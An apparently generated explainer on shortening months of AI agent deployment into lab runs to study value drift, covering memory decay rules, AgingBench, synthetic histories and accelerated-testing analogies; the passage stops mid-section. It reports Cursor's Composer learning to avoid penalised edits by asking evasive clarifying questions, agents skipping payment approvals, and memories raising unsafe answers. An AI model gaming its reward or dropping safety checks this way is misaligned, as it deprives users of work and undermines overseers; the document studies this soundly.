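# Compressing months of AI deployment into laboratory time

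## Why long deployments are shortened, and how

Compressing a deployment means replacing months of an AI agent's ordinary use with a shorter laboratory run meant to cause the same change in the agent. Researchers do this because an agent that keeps memories, or that its developer continues to train, may behave differently after six months of use than it did at release, and very few experiments can run that long. The short run always leaves something out, and whether its result applies to the real deployment depends on whether the missing part was causing the change.

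An agent here is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with its instructions and memory. The tools may let it read a calendar, send email or run code. It works in sessions, which are bounded stretches of work or conversation, and the model by itself retains nothing from one session to the next. Lam, Li and colleagues call such models stateless in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026). Anything that carries over must be kept in a memory store or in the model's weights.

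### Two routes to a changed agent

A memory store is the text or database that an agent writes to and reads from across sessions. An office assistant might note that its user likes short emails, and a week later the software around the model includes that note in the model's input. The note can change the model's behaviour without any change to the model itself. For this reason, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, treat a deployed agent as a model plus its memory pipeline, whose state keeps changing even when the model's weights are frozen. Errors can also build up in the memory store. Lam and colleagues point out that a bad search of a fixed database spoils one answer, whereas a fact distorted in one summary carries over into the next, and a poor way of doing a task can become routine.

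A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Training sets them, and a fine-tuning update changes them through another round of training. Developers fine-tune a model after release to adapt it to new tasks or to improve it using records of how people responded to it.

Value drift is a lasting change, after deployment, in what an agent favours, refuses or pursues, as shown by its behaviour. The definition does not require the agent to have values in any richer sense. An assistant that stops asking for approval before paying invoices has drifted. The definition excludes forgetting, such as losing a client's phone number, which makes an assistant less reliable.

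*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of drift through memory. A user's stored memories include a habit of skimming novels. When that user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, the agent sets validation to "quick", although the job calls for "comprehensive". The researchers built 105 such scenarios, in which personal traits such as thrift or impatience have no bearing on the professional task. They ran eight models on each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased memories. They then measured the share of critical settings that changed from the no-memory value to a worse one. Depending on the model, this share was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones.

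Those are worst-case figures, because a language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to maximize drift. When the researchers moved the memories to other scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4. The benchmark therefore overstates how much drift an ordinary user would see, but memories can still cause drift when their wording doesn't match the task. The experiment is also already compressed, because in the main test the researchers put finished memories straight into the prompt instead of waiting months for them to build up through conversations with a user. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety behaviour also decays as an agent accumulates memories of its own experience.

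Cursor, which makes a coding tool, provides a good example of drift through the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company retrains its model, Composer, on the reactions of real users and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the training reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not receive a penalty for code it did not write. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

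Training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even without a faulty reward. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect, and *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that a sequence of updates in different domains compounds the damage from a single update. Changes to weights are also harder to undo than changes to memory. A developer can delete a memory about novels, but weights hold no such entry, so the developer has to train again or go back to an older version.

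### The trouble with waiting

An office assistant that one person uses for 20 sessions a day will have 3,600 sessions in 180 days. The obvious way to learn whether its behavior drifts over that time is to give it the same tests every week.

Somebody then has to use the office assistant for six months. Field studies with real people tend to stop much earlier. Participants in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) used a companion agent for 14 days at about four sessions a day. That came to some 58 sessions each, less than a sixtieth of the office assistant's total. Long runs are expensive even without people. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) chose the vendors' cheaper models to save money in *Emergence World*, a 15-day simulation of agent societies, and reported one representative run per condition.

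A single run is weak evidence for any claim about drift, because language models vary by chance and a small early difference can grow. A researcher would want perhaps five runs of the office assistant with its memory and five without. In real time, that takes ten users half a year or one user five years. If each run takes 36 hours, all ten can be done one after another in 15 days. Repeating runs is already common in tests that simulate time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which each model manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and the headline score is the average of five such runs.

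The developer may also retire the model before the study ends. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which is a third of the study's length. The page lists researchers' loss of access to models for ongoing and comparative work among the downsides of retirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a version date of September 29, 2025, and Anthropic retired it on November 30, 2026. Those 14 months were long enough for two consecutive 180-day runs but not three. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks.

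Consumer products can change faster than the programming interfaces behind them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. That was 118 days after the model's version date, so a 180-day study of ChatGPT starting on that version date would have lost access to the model about two-thirds of the way through. The model remained available through the developer interface. Studies of drift caused by changes to a model's weights face further limits there. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base models, and from January 6, 2027, even active existing customers cannot start new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform.

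A 180-day study is still possible. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 for retirement no sooner than November 9, 2027, so a study that starts now has time to finish, and researchers who download an open-weight model can keep it as long as they like. Repeating the study later on the same commercial model is much harder. The developer may also have replaced the agent by the time the results arrive.

### Four substitutes

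**Synthetic histories.** Researchers can generate memories or transcripts and give them to an agent in place of those it would have formed through its own sessions. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, made such histories for ten invented professionals. A simulator first decided, session by session, what each person would mention, change or withdraw. Language models then wrote the conversations, and the researchers kept a conversation only if three models agreed that it matched the plan. The histories averaged 155 sessions per person for a week, 615 for a month and 1,991 for a quarter. Tang and Guo (2026), in *MemoryForge*, generate a summary for each routine stretch of a life and simulate in full only the moments that shape the person. The first team wanted to catch agents relying on outdated facts, and the second wanted more human-like characters. Neither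 was studying drift, but a drift experiment could load either kind of history into a memory store in minutes.

**Accelerated schedules.** The agent works through its own sessions, and the laboratory removes the gaps between them. *SCLATE* (2026) gives the agent a simulated clock that runs at normal speed while the agent or one of its tools is active, and jumps ahead when everything is idle. One run covered 40 calendar days in 11 hours. Its 70 jumps skipped every night and weekend and took 22 seconds in total. Scheduled upkeep still ran. For example, at 2 a.m. on one simulated day, the memory system merged eight saved facts into three.

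**Simulated users.** Running sessions back to back requires a user who is always available, so researchers instruct a language model to play that role. In *π-Bench* (2026), one simulated user takes an assistant through 20 linked sessions, and some later requests depend on earlier sessions. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) comes closer to the office assistant. Its agent plans each week, works through the days on an artificial computer full of files, and writes to simulated colleagues whose replies it uses later. The main weakness of this method is that a simulated user may not behave like a real person. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and they cite the resulting modelling error as a reason to train on real users.

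**Condensed fine-tuning.** The last substitute merges many small training rounds into fewer, larger ones. If the office assistant's developer updated it every night, 180 days would bring 180 updates; at Cursor's fastest pace, they would bring 864. A laboratory might pool each month's conversations and train six times. In the real deployment, however, each update changes the model that produces the next day's conversations. Jackson and colleagues try to keep their training data close to the current version of Composer for a related reason: they expect older data to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Pooling a month of conversations from one version removes most of the intermediate updates. A habit like Composer's evasive questions, which may need several rounds to develop, could then be weaker or not appear at all.

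### 180 days in 36 hours

Suppose a laboratory reruns the office assistant's 180 days in 36 hours. The compression ratio is the calendar time represented divided by the laboratory time used:

180 days × 24 hours ÷ 36 hours = 4,320 ÷ 36 = 120

The same calculation gives a ratio of about 87 for the 40-day run in *SCLATE*. The rate of 20 sessions a day is close to the 20 to 22 calculated from the histories from Uddin and colleagues. But those histories are themselves invented, and the people in the companion study had only four sessions a day. Twenty seems reasonable for an assistant that someone keeps open through the working day, but too many for one used occasionally.

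For any such run, we need to know which causes of drift change the agent in the same way as they would in the longer run it replaces. We can't tell this from the ratio, partly because a laboratory can reach a ratio of 120 in two quite different ways.

One way is to keep all 3,600 sessions and remove only the time between them. The sessions still have to run in order, because each one depends on the memories left by the previous one, so they fit into 36 hours only if they average 36 seconds. That is conceivable for short errands with a simulated user who answers at once. If the average session takes five minutes, the full set takes 300 hours, and the ratio cannot rise above 14.4. This method also doesn't reduce the model's own work, because the agent still has to process every session.

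The other way is to drop sessions as well. Only 432 five-minute sessions fit into 36 hours, or 12 percent of the total. The ratio is still 120, but the experiment now also assumes that the missing 3,168 sessions would have had no lasting effect, or that the remaining ones can represent them. A synthetic history goes furthest, since the agent may take part in none of the sessions its memories describe. Condensed fine-tuning can keep every conversation but drop most of the updates.

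The assumption is risky when a few sessions cause most of the drift. Dabas and colleagues found that drift could come close to its maximum even when only a small share of the memories were biased. If just six of the 3,600 sessions produced the memories that matter, a random sample of 432 would miss all six about 46 percent of the time, and the laboratory would wrongly report that the agent was stable.

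## Causes that count steps and causes that follow the clock

Suppose the laboratory keeps all 3,600 of the office assistant's sessions and removes only the waiting between them. The rerun then lasts 1.5 days instead of 180. How much the shorter duration matters depends on what makes the assistant drift.

We can write drift as a function of n, the number of events so far, and t, the elapsed time. An event may be a session, a memory write or a fine-tuning update. In the simplest case the two contributions add up:

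D(n, t) = f(n) + g(t)

The real deployment ends with a drift of f(3,600) + g(180 days), and the rerun ends with f(3,600) + g(1.5 days). Speeding up the sessions preserves f but loses nearly all of g, and extra sessions can't make up for the loss because they only change f. A cause of drift is step-counted if it contributes to f and clock-dependent if it contributes to g.

In real agents, the effects of step count and elapsed time don't simply add up. If a timer deletes a memory in March, every later session runs without it, so elapsed time also changes what the sessions do.

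### Sorting the causes

The risk from memory rewriting grows with the number of rewrites. Many agents condense their notes after each session, and each time they can drop or distort something. Zhu and colleagues followed one fact through a memory system that rewrites its whole summary after every session and must stay within a word limit. The user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4. By session 30, the line about it had moved from 40 percent to 93 percent of the way through the growing text. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite ran over the limit, the software cut off the end, and the brand disappeared. Nothing in this sequence depends on the calendar, so it could happen in an afternoon as easily as in a month.

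Crowding also depends on the number of steps. As a memory store fills with similar entries, a search becomes more likely to return the wrong one, however long the entries took to arrive. The same is true of summarising when an agent condenses its earlier work whenever the text gets too long for the model's input.

Other causes follow the calendar. Developers replace models on particular dates, and some memory systems run maintenance on a schedule. *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot memory that condenses each day's conversations into a summary and a note on the user's personality, then merges the daily versions into overall ones. Over 180 days, the office assistant would write 180 daily summaries of 20 sessions each. A 36-hour rerun spans only two or three dates, so each summary would have to cover 1,200 sessions or more on average and would keep far less detail.

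Sometimes a single setting decides which group a cause belongs to. Lam and colleagues discuss a forgetting rule in which a memory's weight falls as

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here η sets how fast the memory fades, κ sets the shape of the decline, and Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory. Δτ can be in conversational turns or in hours. A faster run leaves the forgetting unchanged if Δτ is in turns, but loses almost all of it if Δτ is in hours. Researchers therefore have to check the agent's code or configuration to know what a shortened run preserves.

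### Memories that fade by the clock

Suppose the office assistant's memories lose half their weight every 30 days, so that a memory of age t days has weight 2^(−t/30). After 180 days, or six half-lives, the oldest memory keeps 1.6 percent of its weight. After a 36-hour rerun, the oldest memory keeps 97 percent. The assistant therefore ends the rerun with six months of memories, all at nearly full weight.

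This can bias the experiment in either direction. The user may have said in the first week that the assistant should ask before paying invoices. If the deployed assistant loses that instruction while the laboratory assistant keeps it, the experiment will not show the drift. If the old memory is harmful, like the one about skimming novels, the experiment will overstate the drift.

The problem goes away if the memory system runs on a simulated clock that advances 180 days during the run. Shortening the half-life from 30 days to 6 hours would also fix this rule, but the researchers would have to rescale every other rule that uses time in the same way.

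Thirty days is a fairly gentle setting. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, recommends multiplying a memory's recency score by 0.90 or 0.95 for each day that passes, which leaves 4 or 21 percent after 30 days. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of 25 characters in a small town, the score is

recency = 0.995^h

where h is the number of hours since the character last retrieved the memory. This halves the score about every 5.8 days. The hours are those of the game, so running the simulation faster does no harm. An office assistant that applied the formula to real hours would have trouble.

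The problem is easy to overlook because the software rescales the recency scores, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1, before combining them with scores for importance and relevance. The oldest unused memory therefore gets 0 and the newest gets 1 in both the deployment and the rerun. But the scores in between differ. An unused memory from exactly halfway through the deployment is 90 days old, and its rescaled score is practically 0. In the rerun, the same memory is 18 hours old and scores 0.48. The deployed assistant would give a score that high only to memories from about the last six days.

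In the rule from Zhong and colleagues, elapsed time and the number of uses work together. They borrow it from Hermann Ebbinghaus's research on human forgetting:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of the memory remains and t is the time since its last use. The strength S starts at 1. Each time the chatbot recalls the memory, S goes up by 1 and t returns to zero. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses this rule with t in days and deletes any memory whose R falls below a threshold.

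At a threshold of 0.05, the level at which *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) classes a memory as forgotten, a new memory lasts three days without use. No memory reaches that age in a 36-hour rerun, so the system never deletes anything. If a client's preference comes up every ten days, the deployed assistant deletes it a week before the second use. In the rerun, the uses are two hours apart, so R is still 0.92 when the preference comes up again, and each recall makes the memory more durable. By the end, the laboratory assistant has a strong memory of a preference that the deployed assistant deleted. Correcting the final drift score can't repair this, because the later sessions themselves have gone differently.

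Existing tests leave this kind of forgetting out. The companion system's evaluation did not simulate the passage of time, so its scores don't reflect the forgetting rule.

### AgingBench

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how an agent's reliability changes over a long series of sessions. They divide the decline into four mechanisms:

- Compression aging: the memory system drops or blurs details as it writes and rewrites. (This has nothing to do with compressing a deployment.)
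- Interference aging: the right fact is still in the memory store, but similar entries crowd it out.
- Revision aging: a fact changes, and the agent answers with an old version.
- Maintenance aging: an operation on the agent, such as replacing its model, removes knowledge it already had.

The first two causes get worse as the memory store grows. Discrete events set off the other two, and in a real deployment those events happen on particular dates.

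A program generates the histories, planting facts about an invented user in ordinary conversations and recording where each one appears. In one history, the user mentions a library membership number in session 1, and an uncle's and a cousin's numbers appear later. At each checkpoint the agent has to give the user's own number, and a fixed rule marks the answer. Each history has 50 to 200 sessions. The study covers six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models, with more than 400 runs.

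The sessions carry dates, but the agent doesn't wait between them. For one of the memory systems, Mem0, the researchers fixed the current date in its prompts so that they could reuse stored model responses. Any behaviour of Mem0 that depended on that date would therefore not have changed.

To study maintenance, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memories at the 30th session, but kept the existing memory store and the model that answers the questions. A paired run continued without the replacement, and the difference between the two runs at session 50 measures the loss the replacement caused. A fast experiment can include a clock-dependent cause in this way, by introducing it at a chosen session. If the office assistant's developer is likely to replace its model on day 90, the laboratory can replace it after session 1,800.

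The main experiments used 50 sessions, with checkpoints from session 8 onward. The results below are for five of the memory systems. The model gpt-6-luna both wrote the memories and answered the questions. Higher numbers mean greater losses.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost to crowding | Outdated answers | Facts lost to model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw conversations) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
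| Self-managed (the model keeps a notebook) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary each session) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating (latest session plus a summary) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Mem0 (extracts and updates separate facts) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

No design did best on everything. Naive RAG lost no facts, but often failed to find the right one. The consolidating memory was good at tracking changes, but lost nearly every fact that the user stated only once.

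A better model helped with some of this. When the model received the full history instead of a memory store, accuracy at session 50 was 8 percent for the older gpt-4o-mini and 94 percent for gpt-6-luna. With Naive RAG, the same upgrade raised accuracy only from 58 to 62 percent, because the model can't use a passage that the search fails to return.

Replacing the model increased the loss of stored facts in some cases and reduced it in others, and newer models did not always do better. In the table, replacing gpt-6-luna with the older gpt-4o-mini made the notebook lose 18 percentage points more of its stored facts than it otherwise would have. The opposite replacement made it keep 21 points more. But replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 made the consolidating memory lose an extra 64 points. The effects also varied a lot between histories. The summary's average loss of 24 points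 has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the table is a poor guide to what any single replacement would do.

The 50-session histories are compressed, since they contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones. This is a reasonable way to study crowding if crowding depends on the number of similar entries. It works less well for a memory that rewrites itself after every session, because that memory goes through 50 rewrites instead of 200. Researchers have to decide what n counts for each cause before they shorten a history.

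AgingBench measures reliability, and none of its results is evidence of value drift, because the answers to its questions are all names and numbers. A rewrite that loses a cosmetics brand could probably also lose an instruction about invoices, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Zhu and colleagues also say that data from real deployments are still needed to check whether these mechanisms compound over weeks of use.

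### What engineers learned from accelerated testing

Manufacturers have had a similar problem for decades. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of communications satellites, whose parts must last 10 or 15 years but can be tested for only eight months. One solution is to use the product more often. A washing machine bearing that lasts a median of 12 years at 8 loads a week lasts about 10 months at 112 loads a week. Running an agent's sessions back to back applies the same idea. The method assumes, as Escobar and Meeker state explicitly, that faster use does not change how many loads the bearing survives. This would not hold if the bearing rusted between loads.

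NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, expresses the speed-up as an acceleration factor, AF:

time to failure in normal use = AF × time to failure in the test

The formula is valid only if the test produces the same failures as normal use, just sooner. Each kind of failure also has its own factor. Engineers often speed up chemical failures with heat, and processes with a higher activation energy respond more strongly. In the handbook's example, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C speeds up a process with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts by a factor of 133, and one with 1.0 electronvolts by a factor of 17,597. A part that can fail in both ways has no single factor, and NIST advises engineers to analyse the two kinds of failure separately.

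The office assistant has no single factor either, although its compression ratio is 120 in all three of the following cases. In the full rerun, it handles 2,400 sessions a day instead of 20, so the factor for a step-counted cause is 120. If there is time for only 432 sessions, the factor is 14.4, and the run represents about three weeks of deployment for that cause. For a clock-dependent cause without a simulated clock, the factor is 1.

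A fast test can also cause failures that would never occur outside it. Escobar and Meeker cite a manufacturer that spent a lot of money removing one such fault. An agent in an accelerated test might record that its user has worked for 36 hours without sleep and start giving advice on that basis. Researchers who saw only a change in the drift score could wrongly conclude that customers will see the same behavior.

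Hu, Barker and colleagues (1993), in *Role of failure-mechanism identification in accelerated testing*, complained that people often ran accelerated tests on electronics without checking that the failure mechanism was the same as in normal use. *A new approach to the extrapolation of accelerated life test data* (1986) found that a constant factor was generally not valid for the complicated materials that connect electronic parts. A constant factor works when a single step governs the whole process, but an agent that rewrites, searches and deletes its memories seems more like those materials.

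### The shape of the curve

If the laboratory can afford only 432 sessions, it must also guess how drift continues afterwards. Say the researchers measure the percentage of invoices that the assistant pays without asking. Here are three invented curves that the percentage might follow:

| Curve | Percentage after n sessions | At 432 sessions | At 3,600 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01n | 4.3 | 36 |
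| Saturating | 10 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000)) | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Threshold | 0.01n up to session 2,000, then 80 | 4.3 | 80 |

With 1,000 test invoices, the standard error at session 432 is about 0.6 percentage points, and the linear and saturating curves differ by only 0.8 points, so the result could easily fit both. More sessions would help, because by session 1,000 the linear curve is at 10 percent and the saturating curve is at 6.3 percent. But no testing before session 2,000 can distinguish the linear curve from the threshold curve. A good statistical fit doesn't help much either, because, as Escobar and Meeker warn, a curve may fit the available data very well and still give nonsense outside their range.

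AgingBench reports a real threshold. In the 200-session histories, Zhu and colleagues varied how many times a fact about the user changed and asked for the current version. Naive RAG was right 97 percent of the time with 6 versions, 96 percent with 10, 53 percent with 20, and 32 percent with 30. Each search returned ten results, and accuracy dropped once there were more versions than the search could return. Nobody could have predicted the drop from the scores at 6 and 10 versions, but someone who knew the search limit might have. Understanding the mechanism can therefore be more useful than collecting more early data. But it doesn't help predict a jump caused by a single incident, which could happen in any session.

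Some evidence suggests that drift can level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift within single conversations. In one task, a model had to write three formal bullet points while the user's requests pulled it increasingly toward a chatty style. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a stable level.

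They explain this with a simple model in which the distance from an equilibrium D* shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each turn, apart from random noise. That gives a saturating curve. To estimate the equilibrium, they fit a line to the change in drift from one turn to the next:

change in drift = a + b × current drift

If b is negative, high drift tends to fall, and the change in drift is zero at D* = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimate of D* was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal.

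A negative b is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise alone makes b negative even when the underlying drift rises in a straight line. If one measurement is high by chance, the next will probably be lower. The steady level of the measurements is better evidence, but the bullet-point task lasted only eight turns. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish the loss of context they studied from a departure from intended values. Their results show that one kind of drift can settle down within a conversation, but they are limited evidence about an assistant that accumulates memories for six months.

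*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects nearly the opposite. It tracks groups of cooperating agents with a stability index that combines 12 measures, such as how consistently the agents use their tools. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Coordination between agents holds steady until about interaction 200 and then drops sharply. If this were right, a short test would badly underestimate later drift.

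However, these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not an observed deployment, so the accelerating decline may simply reflect the simulation's assumptions. Half the workflows had no more than 127 interactions, so fewer support the later part of the curve. The numbers also don't fit together well. The two rates imply a total fall of 0.54 over 200 interactions, yet none of the four groups of measures that make up the index falls by more than 46 percent over 500. Rath leaves open whether drift eventually reaches an equilibrium.

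Neither paper yet gives us a curve we could use to extend the office assistant's first 432 sessions to 3,600. Testing the assistant late in its deployment would be more informative. A laboratory could do that without running the earlier sessions by loading a synthetic history up to, say, session 3,000, provided the history resembled the memories the assistant would have formed itself.

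## Generated memory histories in place of lived experience

Researchers have become good at generating synthetic histories but have done much less to compare them with lived histories, the memories agents form through their own sessions.

### From a persona to a memory store

Tang and Guo's MemoryForge, for example, builds a synthetic history from a persona, a short description such as a divorced 57-year-old truck driver from Texas who likes country music and fishing. A language model fills in missing details, such as where he grew up and what he believes. It then summarises the culture and history around him for each year of his life, and invents five to ten relatives and family friends.

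Next, the model builds a timeline. It picks milestones that must have happened for the description to make sense, at most one for each period of life. It plans the periods backward from the present, giving each a theme, goals and pressures. A checking step looks for gaps between periods and for implausible schooling or careers, and the model revises the plan until it passes.

MemoryForge then generates events at three levels of detail:

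- A routine period becomes a short summary in the first person.
- A habit, such as a weekly fishing trip, becomes one or two sentences with a concrete sensory detail.
- A moment that shapes the person becomes a full scene. One model plans the scene, another decides who acts next and when to stop, and a third plays the main character, including his private thoughts.

Full scenes come mainly from the last five years of the character's life. While simulating a scene, the software retrieves relevant earlier memories, which helps keep the story consistent. The finished summaries, habits and scenes all go into one memory store, from which the agent retrieves whatever suits the situation.

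Tang and Guo wanted more human-like characters and largely got them. On a role-play benchmark with 200 personas, agents using GPT-5.4-Mini scored 4.61 out of 5 with MemoryForge and 4.35 with the best competing method. But the MemoryForge agents scored lowest of the six methods at avoiding toxic replies, with 4.52, compared with 4.97 for agents that had only the short description. In one test, somebody at a festival mocks the truck driver's favourite singer. The agent with only a description replies that people can like different things, while the agent with memories tells the critic to say something decent or keep walking. These agents were playing characters, so this isn't value drift in an assistant, and with a Gemini model the two toxicity-avoidance scores were nearly the same (4.02 and 4.08). Still, the results suggest that a generated past can make an agent less restrained even when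 nobody intended it to.

MemoryForge would need several changes before it could replace six months of the office assistant's work. It creates a person's memories, but the experiment needs the assistant's notes about a person. It also builds the whole memory store in advance and cannot update it as the agent gains new experience.

The backward planning is a more serious problem. MemoryForge starts with an identity and generates a past that leads to it, but a drift experiment is meant to show what an assistant becomes after a given past. If researchers start with an assistant that pays invoices without asking and generate memories to explain it, the experiment will only confirm what they put in. They should generate the user's circumstances and requests without deciding how the assistant ends up.

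The levels of detail also involve an assumption about what matters. Removing the full scenes hurt the characters' choice of actions and way of speaking more than removing either kind of summary, so it made sense to put the most effort into the scenes. But an office assistant's behavior could easily drift because of routine work. Five hundred small invoices that the user approved without comment might affect it more than one memorable argument, and a one-line summary that the user usually approves invoices may not have the same effect.

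### Histories for an office

Other pipelines come closer to what an assistant needs. *Mem-PAL* (2025) expands a user profile into a timeline of several months, turns each month into situations in which the user would want help, and writes activity logs and dialogues for them. *DeltaMem* (2026) generates the memory entries before the dialogue. A model then writes a conversation introducing those facts and records the turn in which each one appears, so that a program can check for omissions. This reverses the order in a deployment, where the conversation comes first and the agent has to work out what to remember.

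An office history also needs tool records, such as calendars, invoices and email, that agree with each other. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), the generator gives employees dated job histories and sets their access rights to match. It ties every document that a task mentions to an exact revision, and rejects the whole organisation if any of these links fails. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) uses an ordinary program to keep the true sequence of events, and language models only to write the text of emails and reports. Over ten incidents, this method scored 0.46 higher on agreement with the true events than one that chains language models together. With chaining, a fact invented in one document passed uncorrected into later ones.

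Researchers can check the generated history with people or with another model. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for contradictions between a simulated user's words and the planned facts, and 99.2 percent of 748 items were consistent. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether a timeline fits its persona, is coherent over one to two years and seems realistic.

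These checks are good at finding contradictions, but they don't measure whether events happen as often as they would in a real office. A history with one disputed invoice a month and one with ten could both pass, but they might produce quite different assistants. Length is another limit, since even the generator Zhu and colleagues built for AgingBench reaches only about 240 sessions, a fifteenth of the office assistant's total.

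### What the agent no longer does

A laboratory can insert a history in three forms, and each one removes a different part of the agent's own work.

| What the laboratory inserts | What the agent still does | What the agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| Finished memory entries | Retrieves and uses them | Doing the work, choosing what to write down and wording it |
| Raw transcripts to summarise | Chooses what to write down and words it | Choosing what to say and do in those sessions |
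| Another model's actions, shown as its own earlier turns | Decides what to do next | All the earlier decisions |

The assistant's choice of what to write down is probably the most important omission from a generated history. Suppose the user gets impatient in 200 of the 3,600 sessions. A generator that has to portray an impatient user might write 200 entries about the impatience, while the assistant might have written three, or just one saying that the user prefers quick answers. If impatience makes the assistant skip approvals, these memory stores could lead to very different amounts of drift.

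An agent's own notes also have gaps. Cheng and colleagues tested an assistant that keeps its memories in the model's input, and traced failures on 29 percent of questions to the step where it should have recorded the information. A generated memory store contains every planned fact unless someone deliberately leaves some out.

An agent given raw transcripts can make its own notes, but the conversations are somebody else's. To measure how much this matters, Cheng and colleagues had simulated users open each conversation with fixed messages about their lives. Ten memory set-ups, all using GPT-4.1-mini, either held the conversations themselves or received ones that GPT-4.1 had held. Cheng and colleagues then asked the same questions in both cases and scored memory from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect access to the facts).

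The set-up that did best in its own conversations scored 0.291 there, but with GPT-4.1's conversations it scored 0.253 and fell to fourth place. A simple search of the raw text improved from 0.227 to 0.241 and rose from eighth place to sixth. Cheng and colleagues think this is because what an agent stores depends on how it talks to the user. For example, an assistant that asks more follow-up questions will have more to write down.

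The differences are fairly small, and with only 20 invented users, some of the reordering could be chance. The test also measures recall, not values. But the results suggest that a researcher comparing two memory designs on another model's transcripts might choose the wrong one.

### When inserted memories change behaviour

Memories can influence an agent that didn't form them. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let agents with fixed personas message each other on simulated social networks and write their own memories. They then gave the memories of an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to 20 other agents, which kept their original personas. On 105 personality measures, the recipients moved about 60 percent of the way toward the donor. The researchers also swapped two agents' memories and conversation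 records and restarted the simulation. Each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

This is encouraging for skipping the sessions, because much of what an agent becomes can be transferred through its records. However, the experiment used only one donor, an extreme one, and one underlying model. The donor had also formed the memories itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a generator could have written equally effective ones.

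*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses generated memory stores made to look as if they had already degraded through use. For each of 108 questions in areas such as health and finance, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a mixture of correct and misleading entries as dated conversations, personal notes, forum posts and general knowledge. The misleading entries are mostly accurate but leave something out. One might record that a medicine relieved a headache without saying who should avoid it. GPT-5.2 and human reviewers checked the entries. Another 83 cases use records of earlier tool use, some of which include mistakes such as sharing a document without verification.

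To see what the memories contributed, the researchers ran some of the models again with no memory. These are the percentages of unsafe responses in the first round:

| Task and model | No memory | Generated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 85.2 |
| Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6 | 84.2 |
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 67.0 |
| Tool tasks, Qwen3-32B | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| Tool tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1 | 78.3 |

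The memories had a large effect on the models' answers to the questions but almost none on the tool tasks, which the models handled badly even without memories. Without the no-memory runs, readers could easily have blamed the memories for the failures on both. The comparison can't separate the effect of misleading memories from the effect of having any memories at all, so a memory store with only correct entries would also have helped.

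The effect also depends on the software that manages the memories. When Xie and colleagues moved the tool records into A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 77 to 60 percent. A laboratory should therefore load its history into the same memory system the deployed agent uses.

Each case ran for three rounds, and the agent's answers went into its memory after each round. Across all nine models, the average rate of unsafe answers was 76 percent in the first round, 78 in the second and 75 in the third. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the rate rose from 76 to 84 to 86 percent. Most of the unsafe behaviour was there from the start, because the researchers had given the agents misleading memories. The benchmark can show how an agent behaves once its memory contains misleading memories, but not whether six months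 of office work would produce them.

### Real conversations and unrelated ones

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real histories from 38 US college students in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The students used GPT-4.1 Mini instead of their usual chatbots for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation with the model, with an average of 90 queries.

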